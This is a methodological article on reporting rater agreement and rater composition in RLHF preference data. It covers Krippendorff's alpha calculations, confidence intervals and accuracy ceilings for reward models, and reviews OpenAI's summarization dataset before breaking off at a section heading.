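# Reporting rater agreement and rater composition in human preference data for AI alignment

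## How preference data are made and what content analysis requires of human coding

Preference data are records of which of two or more responses from a language model a person judged better. Developers use them to train chatbots, chiefly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and to compare finished models. How trustworthy the data are depends on how often the people who judged, called raters, agreed with one another. It also depends on rater composition, which covers who the raters were, how the developer recruited them and how many labels each one supplied.

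Communication researchers use content analysis to systematically code newspapers, broadcasts and speeches by hand. Like preference raters, coders read something and assign it to a category. Since the 1950s, the field has developed rules for showing that other people would have assigned it to the same category.

### From a prompt to a reward model

A comparison consists of one prompt and two responses. In an invented example, a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. Response A warns in two sentences that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect and strain the kidneys. Response B wrongly assures the user, in four tidy paragraphs, that the two drugs do not interact. A rater reads both responses and picks one.

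Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, describes the interfaces raters use to compare answers. In an early one from Anthropic, the rater holds a conversation with the model, chooses between two candidate answers, and can add notes or rate the conversation as a whole. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Others offer eight points and no tie, so the rater has to favor one answer. Before training, developers commonly reduce the scale to a binary signal of chosen and rejected, which no longer distinguishes a rater who barely preferred one answer from a rater who found the other useless.

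That record is used to train a reward model, a second model that gives each response a numerical score. The standard reward model predicts that a rater will prefer A to B with probability 1/(1 + e^(s_B − s_A)), where s_A and s_B are the two scores, and training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. If the rater picked B, training raises the score of a false answer about medicine. The chatbot is then trained to produce responses that score highly, so the reward model stands in for the rater on many responses that no person will read.

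Human judgment shapes preference data at several points besides the rater's choice between responses. The rater may also have written the prompt, and Lambert treats it as an open question whether one person should do both, given the risk of rewarding flattery. The developer and the data vendor agree on instructions, often a detailed document of corner cases and priorities, which may specify whether accuracy outranks a friendly tone. The vendor delivers labels in weekly batches, and buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early labels for poor quality. The finished file of chosen and rejected responses records almost none of these decisions.

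Outsiders seldom get more than the data file. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The label "chosen" means only that a response was judged better than the alternative on the screen, and both responses may be wrong.

### The same work in content analysis

Content analysts give coders a task similar to the preference rater's, but they set it up differently. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example in which five people judged 40 newspaper articles about a political race, drawn at random from a week's coverage in one paper. The unit, meaning the thing that receives a code, is the article in this example and the comparison in preference data. After training, the coders worked alone, deciding whether each article's tone made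 the challenger look like a sure loser (0), somewhat competitive (1), competitive (2) or a likely winner (3).

Content analysis relies on a codebook, which contains the written definitions, rules and examples that coders use to make their judgments. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, describe the procedure. The researcher drafts the codebook, trains the coders, and informally checks their agreement on a few units, ideally from outside the study. If they disagree too much, the researcher revises the instructions and checks again. The coders then complete a formal pilot on about 30 units without consulting each other. During the full coding that follows, at least two coders independently judge a reliability sample of no fewer than 50 units or 10% of the total, and rarely more than 300 units.

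The remaining units usually get one coder each. Good agreement on the reliability sample justifies dividing up the rest, since it suggests that who coded which unit makes little difference. Preference datasets divide the labour in the same way, often into smaller shares. Their counterpart to the reliability sample is the overlap sample, the comparisons that two or more raters judged independently, and agreement cannot be calculated without it.

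### Agreement and being right

Reliability is the degree to which judgments can be reproduced. Klaus Krippendorff, the communication scholar whose coefficient the field now often uses, distinguishes three kinds. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff defines stability as the consistency of one coder who codes the same documents again later. For raters, this is within-rater consistency, such as whether someone who chose B in March would choose B again in April. Reproducibility, or replicability, is the consistency of different coders who work separately from the same instructions. It falls when coders read the instructions differently, and also when each coder is unstable. Accuracy is the match between the codes and a trusted standard, such as a pharmacist's answer to the ibuprofen question.

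Accuracy would be the strongest evidence of reliability, but measuring it requires a trusted standard. Such standards rarely exist, and where one does, there is little left to code. Krippendorff therefore prefers to measure reproducibility, although this can miss some errors.

Suppose the instructions ask which response is more accurate, and two raters without medical knowledge judge 100 comparisons like the one about ibuprofen. Neither can check the facts, so both rely on length and polish and choose the longer response every time. They agree on all 100 comparisons and would do so again next month. Their labels are stable and reproducible, but they measure length instead of accuracy. Checking the labels against a pharmacist's answer key would reveal the problem, but the agreement figure would not. The example is only mildly exaggerated, since Lambert lists verbosity among the known biases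 in how people compare responses.

Judgments are valid if they measure what their users say they measure. Lombard and colleagues call reliability a necessary but not sufficient condition for validity, and the two can even conflict. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) point out in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that a rule such as "count the occurrences of this keyword" is trivially replicable but usually fails to capture the concept the researcher cared about.

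When two raters disagree about which answer is more accurate, one of them has erred or the question was unclear. But they can disagree about which answer they like better without either making an error, so reproducibility, or agreement across raters, is a weaker test for preference data. Stability, or whether a rater gives the same judgment again, is still a good test, because a judgment that changes on a second look is poor evidence of what the rater prefers.

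### From percent agreement to alpha

The oldest measure is percent agreement, the share of paired judgments of the same item that are identical. It includes agreement that occurs by chance, which is high when there are only two categories. Lombard and colleagues imagine two coders who sort 100 units into "has the property" and "lacks it" without knowing what the property is. They will agree about half the time. Choosing between response A and response B is the same kind of task, so chance alone would produce roughly 50% agreement on preferences.

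Raw agreement is even more misleading when the categories are skewed. In another of their examples, each coder says "yes" to 90 of 100 units, and the two give the same answer on 82. Two people who said "yes" at random nine times in ten would also agree on 82% of the units (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so the coders' agreement gives no information about the units.

William Scott's pi, proposed in 1955, subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement and divides the result by its maximum possible value. Zero means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Scott calculated chance agreement from the two coders' pooled use of the categories. Jacob Cohen's kappa, proposed in 1960, has the same form but uses each coder's category frequencies separately. Hayes and Krippendorff object that kappa can therefore be higher when coders differ systematically. For example,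 if one rater chooses A in 75 of 100 comparisons, the other chooses it in 25, and they agree on 50, pi is 0 but kappa is 0.20. The difference comes entirely from the raters' opposite leanings.

Both measures were designed for two coders and unordered categories. Krippendorff's alpha, which dates from 1970, works with any number of coders, allows for missing judgments, and can treat small disagreements on a scale as less serious than large ones. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. With two coders, unordered categories and plenty of data, alpha is practically equal to Scott's pi.

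Researchers have never fully agreed on which coefficient to use. Lombard and colleagues found no consensus on a single best index and noted that some methodologists preferred kappa. Krippendorff replied in *Reliability in Content Analysis* (2004) that misconceptions about these measures were widespread, and offered different recommendations. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, had already urged computational linguists to adopt the solution used in content analysis, which was then kappa. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, later leaned towards weighted, alpha-type coefficients for many tasks, but warned that their values are even harder to interpret.

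### What .800 and .667 are for

Krippendorff's textbook sets out the customary thresholds for alpha, advising analysts to rely on variables that reach .800 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between .667 and .800. The higher threshold dates to the 1980 edition, which observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when the reliability of the coding was below .8. It is a rule of thumb for how much coding error that kind of study can tolerate. A reward model is fitted to many thousands of labels at once and does not correlate pairs of coded variables, so the reasoning behind .800 does not automatically apply to it.

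Lombard and colleagues use slightly different thresholds. They accept .90 nearly always, .80 in most situations and .70 in some exploratory studies, and they allow lower values for stricter coefficients such as alpha.

Hayes and Krippendorff argue that a minimum for agreement should establish whether the remaining unreliability is tolerable for the planned analysis. Researchers often test whether agreement is better than chance, but the two call that question irrelevant, since data can comfortably beat chance and still be too noisy to use. In their newspaper example, alpha for the five coders was .76, with a 95% confidence interval from .71 to .81. The probability that the true value lay below .70 was about 1%, and the probability that it lay below .80 was about 95%. The codes are therefore almost certainly reliable enough for an analysis that requires an alpha of .70, but very likely not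 for one that requires .80.

The minimum acceptable alpha also helps determine how much double coding a study needs. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a page in the manual for the text-coding program ATLAS.ti, follows Krippendorff in basing the sample size on the smallest acceptable alpha (.667, .800 or .900) and the chosen level of statistical significance. An analyst therefore has to choose a threshold before drawing the sample.

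### What makes an agreement figure count

A high alpha is weak evidence of reliability if the coders discussed the task with each other. Krippendorff sets conditions on the data used to calculate reliability, and the strictest concerns independence. Coders must not communicate about the task, and they must all work from identical written instructions "and only these". Researchers who recruit friends or people with a stake in the result, train coders thoroughly without writing the training down, or let coders settle doubts by consensus get agreement that strangers with the same codebook could not reproduce.

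The researcher therefore has to measure agreement before resolving any disagreement. Disagreements can be resolved afterwards, and Lombard and colleagues allow a majority vote, an expert tie-breaker, discussion, or a random pick between the coders' decisions. But the published coefficient should come from the coders' original judgments. The equivalent for preference data is pre-filtering agreement, which the developer computes before removing any rater, label or item because of disagreement.

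The double-coded units must also represent all the data whose reliability is in question. Hayes and Krippendorff ask for a random sample of those data, or something close to one. Agreement on a sample of easy prompts would be weak evidence of agreement on hard ones.

Content analysis also sets conditions on the coders themselves, including their composition as a group. Krippendorff wants coders whose qualifications are common enough that others could replace them, and enough coders to reflect the diversity of the people who will have to understand the results, which may take more than two. For a chatbot used worldwide, a handful of contractors from one country would not meet this last condition.

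Readers can check any of this only if the study discloses it. Lombard and colleagues end their guidelines with nine items that every report should contain. They had also coded 200 content analyses published from 1994 to 1998, of which 137 reported reliability in some form. For several of the nine items, they counted how many of those 137 left the item out.

| What to disclose | Counterpart in preference data | Left out by |
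|---|---|---|
| Size of the reliability sample, how the researcher drew it, and why that way | Number of comparisons with two or more raters, and how the developer chose them | 38% (size) |
| Relation of the reliability sample to the full sample | Whether the overlap sample comes from the released data | no count |
| Number of reliability coders, and whether they include the researchers | Number of raters in the overlap sample, and whether staff took part | 9% (number) |
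| Amount of coding by each coder | Labels per rater | no count |
| The coefficient, and the reason for choosing it | The same | most |
| Reliability of each variable, on each coefficient | Agreement for each question put to raters | 59% |
| Approximate hours of training | The same | 86% |
| How the researcher resolved disagreements | How several judgments became one label | 74% |
| Where to obtain the codebook and procedures | Where to obtain the rater instructions | no count |

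Under the guidelines, researchers also should not report percent agreement alone or average reliability scores across variables, since a high score on an easy variable can hide a low score on another. Nor should they use correlation coefficients, which measure whether two coders' scores rise and fall together and can be high even when the coders never give the same score. The guidelines also rule out having coders judge different, partly overlapping sets of units, which large preference datasets can hardly avoid. Hayes and Krippendorff's later advice is more usable here because alpha was designed to tolerate missing judgments.

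### How well the field has kept its rules

Content analysts have often ignored these requirements. The fullest count comes from *Assessing the Reporting of Reliability in Published Content Analyses* (Lovejoy, Watson and colleagues, 2014), which examined 581 articles from three leading communication journals between 1985 and 2010. The study followed the requirements in its own coding, with three pilot rounds, a random sample of 86 articles coded twice, and a separate alpha for each of six variables, ranging from .84 to .93.

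Of the 581 articles, 140 (24%) had no reliability check. Among the other 441, 64% gave the number of units in the check, 37% used a random sample or the full set of units, and 34% explained how the sample was drawn. Nearly half (49%) used a coefficient that corrects for chance. Only 27% reported a coefficient for every variable, which is about one in five of all 581 articles.

Reliability reporting improved unevenly over the period. The odds that an article stated the size of its reliability sample rose by about 4% a year, and all three journals got better at reporting a coefficient for every variable. But articles in 2010 were no more likely than those in 1985 to use a random reliability sample or to explain how they had chosen it. Lovejoy and colleagues suggest that this may be because textbooks gave plenty of advice on coefficients and much less on sampling. A later review of 672 articles,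 *Three Decades of Reliability in Communication Content Analyses*, covered articles up to 2014 and found the same general improvement, with slight declines in the latest years. By then alpha had become the most used coefficient.

### Coders without training

Preference raters often get less preparation than content analysis prescribes. Human coders in a recent study by Nakamura and colleagues were also underprepared by that standard. The study compared large language models with human coders and, to keep the comparison fair, gave the humans nothing that the models lacked. The three authors, doctoral students with training in political science, coded 100 texts for each of 14 published studies. They worked from written codebooks with no coder training, no pilot and no discussion of hard cases.

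Alpha ranged from −.022 for spotting emotive rhetoric in parliamentary speeches to .869 for negative campaigning. Eleven of the 14 tasks fell below .667, and only one exceeded .800. *ESG Sentiment Analysis* (Derrick, 2024) reports a similar result with even less guidance. Four researchers labelled 150 tweets as positive, negative or neutral on environmental and social issues without a coding scheme, and their agreement was .364.

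The lack of training may not explain all of the low agreement. Nakamura and colleagues had no trained group for comparison, and two other factors lowered alpha. In four tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, so chance agreement was high; one of these tasks had 90% raw agreement but an alpha of only .372. The codebooks were also reconstructed from the published articles, and rewriting one of them raised alpha from about .27 to .64. When the same three people used the original codebooks of two further studies, their average alphas were .51 and .55, compared with .45 and .56 among those studies' own coders. Some of the disagreement evidently comes from the texts and the instructions, and training may not remove it.

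Nakamura and colleagues also had subject experts code 20 texts from each of two tasks. On the ten texts per task that divided the language models least, the experts agreed with one another 93% of the time, as did the three authors. The crowd workers, who were recruited online as many preference raters are, agreed 60% of the time on those texts. On the ten most divisive texts per task, agreement fell to 60% among both the experts and the authors, and was 66% among the crowd workers. The difficulty of the texts explains why the experts split, but not why the crowd workers disagreed so often about the easy ones.

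## Calculating Krippendorff's alpha for pairwise preferences

Krippendorff's alpha compares how often raters disagreed with how often they would have disagreed if their labels had nothing to do with the responses. Its formula is

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement among the raters, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. As with Scott's pi, an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means that raters disagree more often than chance predicts. A pairwise preference has only two possible values, so the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

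### Building the coincidence table

Suppose three raters judge six comparisons. L means a rater preferred the left response, R means the rater preferred the right one, and a dash marks a missing label. The labels for the six comparisons are LLL, RR-, LRL, RRR, L-R and RLR.

Krippendorff's method starts by listing, for each comparison, every pair of labels from two different raters. Each pair is listed twice, once in each order, because the raters have no order. A comparison labeled LRL yields six ordered pairs: two LL, two LR and two RL. The method then divides these counts by one less than the number of labels on the comparison. For LRL the divisor is 2, so the comparison adds 1 to each of LL, LR and RL. The division makes each comparison count in proportion to its number of labels. Without it, a comparison with three labels would contribute six pairs, while one with two labels would contribute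 only two.

| Comparison | LL | LR | RL | RR | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLL | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| RR- | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| LRL | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| RRR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| L-R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| RLR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 16 |

The bottom row is the coincidence table. Its cells add up to 16, the number of labels, of which 7 are L (4 + 3) and 9 are R (3 + 6). A comparison with only one label would be left out, since that label has no other to pair with.

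The matching cells, LL and RR, hold 10 of the 16, so agreement is 62.5% and D_o is 6/16, or 0.375. For D_e, imagine putting all 16 labels in a bag and drawing two. The chance that they differ is 2 × 7 × 9 / (16 × 15), or 0.525. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.375/0.525 = 0.286. With only two values, Krippendorff's short form gets there in one step:

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × o_LR / (n_L × n_R) = 1 − (15 × 3) / (7 × 9) = 0.286

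Here n is the number of labels, n_L and n_R are the numbers of L and R labels, and o_LR is the value in the LR cell of the table.

Skipping the table is easier for a large file. *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for redacting documents, gives the equivalent formula for two labels and a varying number of raters. A comparison with l votes for L and r votes for R contributes 2lr / (l + r − 1) to the disagreement, and D_o is the sum of these contributions divided by n. LRL contributes 2 × 2 × 1 / 2 = 2, which matches the total of its LR and RL cells.

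Even percent agreement is ambiguous when some labels are missing. Of the 14 pairs of raters in the six comparisons, 9 agree, or 64.3%. Averaging the agreement rates of the six comparisons gives 61.1%, and the coincidence table gives 62.5%. The three methods differ only in how much weight they give to comparisons with more labels, but a reader needs to know which one a paper used to recalculate its percentage.

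### A shortcut from percent agreement

Most published figures for preference data are percentages, and there is a quick way to turn them into an approximate alpha. In a large sample, drawing two labels from the bag gives a D_e of 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of L labels. If the interface places the two responses left and right at random, and raters have no habit of favoring one side, p is close to one half and so is D_e. Observed disagreement is 1 minus the agreement a, so

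alpha ≈ 1 − (1 − a) / 0.5 = 2a − 1

Agreement of 63% therefore gives an alpha of about 0.26, and 73% gives 0.46. To reach the customary thresholds of 0.667 and 0.800, raters would have to agree on about 83% and 90% of comparisons.

The shortcut gives 0.25 instead of 0.286 for the six comparisons. Nearly all of the gap comes from the small sample. Removing one label from a set of 16 noticeably raises the chance that the next one drawn differs from it, and alpha accounts for this. With a thousand labels, the adjustment changes alpha by less than 0.001.

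The shortcut stays close to the actual alpha when raters mildly prefer one side. If they choose the left response 60% of the time and agree on 63% of comparisons, D_e is 0.48 and alpha is 0.23, while the shortcut gives 0.26. The shortcut fails when one label is much more common than the other. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers agree on 6 of 10 items, and 14 of their 20 labels are 0. The shortcut would give 0.20, but the actual alpha is 0.095.

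Alpha for preference data can depend on whether the file records which model won or which side won. Suppose it records the model, the newer model wins 80% of the votes, and raters agree on 73% of comparisons. Expected disagreement (D_e) falls to 0.32 and alpha to 0.16, although coding the same judgments by side would give an alpha of 0.46. Coding by side is better for measuring whether raters can tell the two responses apart, because random placement makes the side itself uninformative. A published alpha is hard to interpret unless the developer states which coding it used.

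### Ties and strength of preference

If the interface allows ties, there are three possible labels, and the analyst must choose a distance that sets how serious each kind of disagreement is. The nominal distance treats every mismatch as equally serious. The interval distance is the squared difference between scale values, so with left, tie and right coded as −1, 0 and 1, a disagreement between left and right counts four times as much as one between left and tie. Krippendorff's ordinal distance depends on how many of the assigned labels lie between two ranks. On this three-point scale, it gives the same alpha as the interval distance whenever left and right are equally common.

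The choice matters a lot. Suppose two raters judge 100 comparisons. They both say left on 28, right on 28 and tie on 6. On another 28, one says tie while the other picks a side, and on the last 10 they pick opposite sides.

| Treatment of the same 100 comparisons | Agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Three labels, all mismatches equal | 62% | 0.41 |
| Three labels, squared distance | 62% | 0.58 |
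| Comparisons with any tie removed | 85% | 0.70 |

The raters are the same in every row. Agreement looks highest in the last row, which is also the easiest to produce by accident because developers who train on binary choices often have no use for ties. That row covers only pairs of raters who both had a clear opinion.

The same effect appears in Krippendorff's own data, where four observers code 12 items on a scale from 1 to 5. Alpha rises from .743 with nominal distances to .815 with ordinal and .849 with interval distances, because most of the observers' disagreements are between neighboring values.

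For graded preferences, a distance function that suits the rating scale may not suit the way the labels are used. On an eight-point scale with no tie, ratings of 4 and 5 favor opposite responses but have a squared distance of 1, while ratings of 5 and 8 favor the same response but have a squared distance of 9. If the developer reduces the ratings to chosen and rejected, only the disagreement between 4 and 5 remains. The relevant alpha for such a training set is the one calculated on the binary labels. An interval alpha on the full scale measures whether the strength ratings themselves can be reproduced.

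*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) calculated alpha with ordinal distances for MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations in which people choose between model A, model B and a tie. Of its roughly 2,400 examples, 761 had labels from at least two people. Alpha between those people was 0.478, while their accuracy, meaning how often they matched the majority of the human votes, was 82.7%. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but that is probably only part of the reason. Matching the majority is also easier than matching one other person, especially when a rater's own vote helped to form the majority, so the 82.7% should not be used in the 2a − 1 shortcut.

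### What agreement implies for a reward model

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is how often it gives the higher score to the response that the rater chose. This accuracy can exceed the rate at which raters agree with each other. If two people agree only 63% of the time, a model can still agree with them more often, because a second rater is a poor predictor of the first.

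The argument assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their labels are independent given the comparison. For each comparison, let m be the share of raters who would choose the more popular response. Two raters drawn at random agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². A perfect reward model always predicts the more popular response, so it matches a new rater's label with probability m. If 80% of raters prefer one response, two raters agree 68% of the time, but the model matches a new rater 80% of the time.

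To get from one comparison to a whole dataset, write m as 1/2 + d, so that d measures how far opinion on a comparison is from an even split. Agreement on that comparison is then 1/2 + 2d², and the best possible accuracy is 1/2 + d. Average agreement a therefore fixes the average of d², at (2a − 1)/4. The accuracy ceiling depends on the average of d, which can still vary:

- The ceiling is highest when every comparison is equally contested. An average can never exceed the square root of the average square, so the mean of d is at most √(2a − 1)/2, and the ceiling is (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.
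- It is lowest when d takes only its extreme values, with some comparisons unanimous and the rest coin flips. Since d is never more than 1/2, d² is never more than d/2. The mean of d is then at least a − 1/2, and the ceiling is a.

These limits are an old result in pattern recognition, the Cover and Hart inequality. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) extended it to all distributions of the data. Cover and Hart compared the best possible classifier with one that copies the label of the most similar known case. With unlimited data, copying that label amounts to asking a second rater about the same item, so this classifier's error rate equals the rate at which raters disagree.

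| Agreement | Approximate alpha | Ceiling if comparisons are unanimous or coin flips | Ceiling if all are equally contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.16 | 58% | 70% |
| 63% | 0.26 | 63% | 75.5% |
| 73% | 0.46 | 73% | 83.9% |
| 83.3% | 0.667 | 83.3% | 90.8% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 90% | 94.7% |

A reward model might score 70% on labels from raters who agree 63% of the time. If the comparisons are all equally contested, with about three in four raters preferring the same response, the model can still gain 5.5 points. If raters are unanimous on 26% of comparisons and split evenly on the other 74%, a score of 70% is impossible under the two assumptions, and the developer should look for a leak between training and test data or for labels that were not independent. Average agreement is 63% in both cases, but that single percentage does not show how agreement is spread over the comparisons.

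Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used a simulation to test the common belief that agreement between annotators limits how well a model can perform. Two simulated annotators labeled items at random, with probabilities that depended on one variable. A simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels and then predicted 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.16, but the model's kappa with the annotators was about 0.35. Because the two labels are equally common, these correspond to roughly 58% agreement and 67.5% accuracy, which is inside the range in the table. The model did better because it always predicted the likelier label, while each annotator sometimes gave the less likely one.

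Richie and colleagues then made the task more realistic. They gave the annotators different thresholds, made their choices less erratic, and hid from the model a second variable that the annotators used. The model's performance was still higher than the annotators' agreement under many combinations of these settings, but it was lower in some where the hidden variable had enough weight. A real reward model also misses part of what raters respond to, so its accuracy may be well below the ceiling.

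Narrowing the range takes at least four labels per comparison. A third label does not help, because the rate at which three raters are unanimous also depends only on the average of d². With 63% agreement and random placement, that rate is 44.5% whether the disagreement is concentrated or evenly spread. With four raters, votes split two against two on about 28% of comparisons if most of them are coin flips, and on about 21% if all are equally contested. A few hundred comparisons with four labels each would be enough to tell these extremes apart.

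Another approach is to estimate the ceiling directly from the vote shares, but this tends to overestimate it when there are few votes. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, use the fact that the lowest achievable error is the average of the minority share, min(p, 1 − p). They prove that replacing the true share with the observed one underestimates this error on average, and so overestimates the ceiling. For a pure coin flip with three labels, the votes are unanimous one time in four and split two to one otherwise. The estimated error averages 25% when the truth is 50%, so a dataset of pure noise would appear to allow 75% accuracy. The bias shrinks quickly with more labels on clear-cut items but slowly on contested ones. In their image-recognition example, with about 50 labels per image and very clear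 classes, it is at most 0.3 percentage points. It can be much larger in preference data with three labels per comparison.

All of this applies when accuracy is measured against one new label. If it is measured against the majority vote of a very large panel, a perfect model could reach 100% on the equally contested comparisons, because the majority would prefer the same response every time.

### Confidence intervals

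An overlap sample is usually a small part of a dataset, so its alpha is uncertain. The six-comparison example is an extreme case. Removing the LLL comparison lowers its alpha from 0.286 to 0, and removing the L-R comparison instead raises it to 0.46.

For two raters and balanced labels, the standard confidence interval for a percentage gives a rough interval for alpha. If the raters agree on 63 of 100 comparisons, the 95% interval for agreement runs from about 53.5% to 72.5%, which corresponds to an alpha of 0.07 to 0.45. With 1,000 comparisons and the same agreement rate, the interval narrows to 60% to 66%, or an alpha of 0.20 to 0.32. A hundred double-labeled comparisons can show that agreement is better than chance, but they give only an imprecise estimate of how much better.

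The bootstrap works for any number of raters and any pattern of missing labels. It imitates drawing a new overlap sample by resampling the one at hand:

1. Draw comparisons at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample, keeping all the labels on each comparison together.
2. Calculate alpha for the new sample.
3. Repeat a thousand times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

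Keeping each comparison's labels together is essential because shuffling individual labels between comparisons would destroy the agreement that alpha measures. It is less obvious whether to recalculate D_e each time. *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021), a paper on a software package, kept D_e fixed at its original value and reported good results. On Krippendorff's 12 items, this method gave an interval from 0.46 to 1.00 around an alpha of 0.74. But *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (Hughes, 2022) found that, in simulations with 64 scores, intervals with a fixed D_e were far too narrow except when alpha was low.

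Recalculating D_e helped considerably, but the intervals were still too narrow with few items because the resampled sets contained many duplicates. For small samples, Hughes recommends the jackknife, which leaves out each item in turn and estimates the uncertainty from how much the estimate of alpha changes. The problem should be milder for preference data, which tend to have low alphas and can have hundreds of doubly labeled comparisons. Recalculating D_e takes almost no computation in any case.

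A bigger risk with preference data is resampling the wrong unit. Many comparisons come from the same conversation, because the rater picks a reply, the conversation continues, and two more replies appear. These comparisons share a topic and a user, and often the raters too. If raters agree about one turn, they are more likely to agree about the next, so four turns of one conversation contain less information than four unrelated comparisons. Resampling the comparisons separately therefore makes the confidence interval too narrow. Drawing whole conversations with replacement, and keeping every comparison in each one, fixes this problem.

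This matters more when agreement is strongly correlated across turns in the same conversation. Suppose 1,000 comparisons come from 250 conversations of four comparisons each, and the correlation in agreement between any two turns in a conversation is 0.3. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so the sample is equivalent to about 526 independent comparisons, and the margin of error widens from 3.0 to 4.1 percentage points. Shared prompts can have the same effect. The 761 MT-Bench examples come from only 80 questions, so an interval for their alpha should be computed by resampling the questions.

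Even a correct confidence interval computed by resampling conversations reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of comparisons. If a dataset relies on eight raters, the interval does not measure how alpha would change with eight different raters.

### One alpha, several explanations

An agreement of 63% and an alpha of 0.26 could come from any of these groups of raters:

- About half the raters read carefully and always agree with one another, while the other half click at random.
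- All the raters are careful, but only 26% of the comparisons have a clear winner. In the rest, the two responses are so similar that people choose on a whim.
- The raters form two equal camps, one that likes short answers and one that likes detail. Everyone agrees with their own camp every time, and the camps favor the same response in 26% of comparisons.

A developer would want to replace raters in the first case and find more distinct responses in the second. In the third, the labels are fine, and someone has to decide whom the chatbot should please. The camps also violate the assumption that raters are interchangeable. A reward model could predict every label if it were given each rater's camp, but at most 63% of them without that information.

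Alpha cannot distinguish these cases because the coincidence table discards the raters' identities. Rater IDs would reveal the two camps, and having raters label the same pairs twice would reveal the random clickers. Alpha for these repeated labels is calculated the same way, treating a rater's first and second judgments as if they came from two raters. Haldar and Hockenmaier calculated this alpha for language models acting as judges. The most consistent of their three models, Qwen 3, had an alpha of only 0.563 with itself over three runs on MT-Bench, and gave the same verdict all three times in 61.3% of cases.

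High values also need explaining. The two raters who always chose the longer answer about ibuprofen would have an alpha of 1. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language data, James (2026) warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and may inflate agreement. A vendor that cut the time allowed for each comparison could therefore see alpha rise as the labels got worse. James recommends publishing evidence of validity alongside agreement, such as examples of ambiguous cases or comparisons with an outside reference.

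## OpenAI's and Anthropic's early datasets: agreement reported as one percentage

Three papers from 2020 to 2022 did much to establish how developers collect preference data and what they report about it. OpenAI wrote two of them, one on summarization and one on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Anthropic wrote the third, on its Helpful and Harmless data. Their most quoted agreement figures measure different things. The summarization paper's 73% is agreement between researchers, the InstructGPT paper's 73% is agreement between raters, and the Anthropic paper's 63% is agreement between researchers and raters.

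### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. Raters read a post and two summaries, then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. OpenAI trained a reward model on their choices and released 64,832 of the comparisons.

In an earlier project, raters had liked summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor, so this time OpenAI looked for raters who judged as the researchers did. The researchers compared summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few raters, and drafted instructions. Later recruits came from the freelancing site Upwork and the labeling companies Scale and Lionbridge. They practiced on a shared set of comparisons, and for some they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept recruits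 who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and fired the lowest performers during the project.

The instructions list six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, but leave the trade-offs between them to "practice and feedback on our website". A content analyst would object that people given only the written instructions could not reproduce judgments learned this way. Raters could also discuss difficult comparisons in a shared chat room, so their labels were not fully independent. Discussion can greatly increase agreement. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed.

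OpenAI sent most comparisons to one rater, but 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which let OpenAI measure agreement. Raters agreed on 72% of comparisons in the training data. On comparisons between summaries from a single model, raters matched the researchers 77 ± 2% of the time, while the researchers matched each other 73 ± 4% of the time. The ± values are one standard error, so the four-point difference could easily be chance. OpenAI left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent.

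When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority label of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, which gives a clue about how the disagreement was spread across comparisons. If people disagreed only on comparisons where each person's choice was a coin flip, the majority label would also be a coin flip on those comparisons, and it would match a researcher no more often than a single rater did. If all comparisons were equally contested, about 83% of people would favor the same summary in each one, and the majority would match a researcher 78% of the time. Both calculations treat raters and researchers as interchangeable. The observed 77% is close to the equally contested case, which suggests that most comparisons had a favorite that a sizable minority rejected. The evidence is weak because the paper gives no sample size for this result, but it fits the paper's finding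 that leaving out the raters with the poorest agreement did not improve the reward model.

A reviewer for NeurIPS 2020, which accepted the paper, called the human evaluation careful but had trouble working out the total number of judgments. The data file is more informative than many later ones. The sample record in its documentation, OpenAI's *summarize from feedback*, includes a code for the worker, the worker's confidence and the batch. Where two workers labeled the same pair of summaries, an outsider can compare their labels and calculate alpha.

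### InstructGPT's 40 contractors

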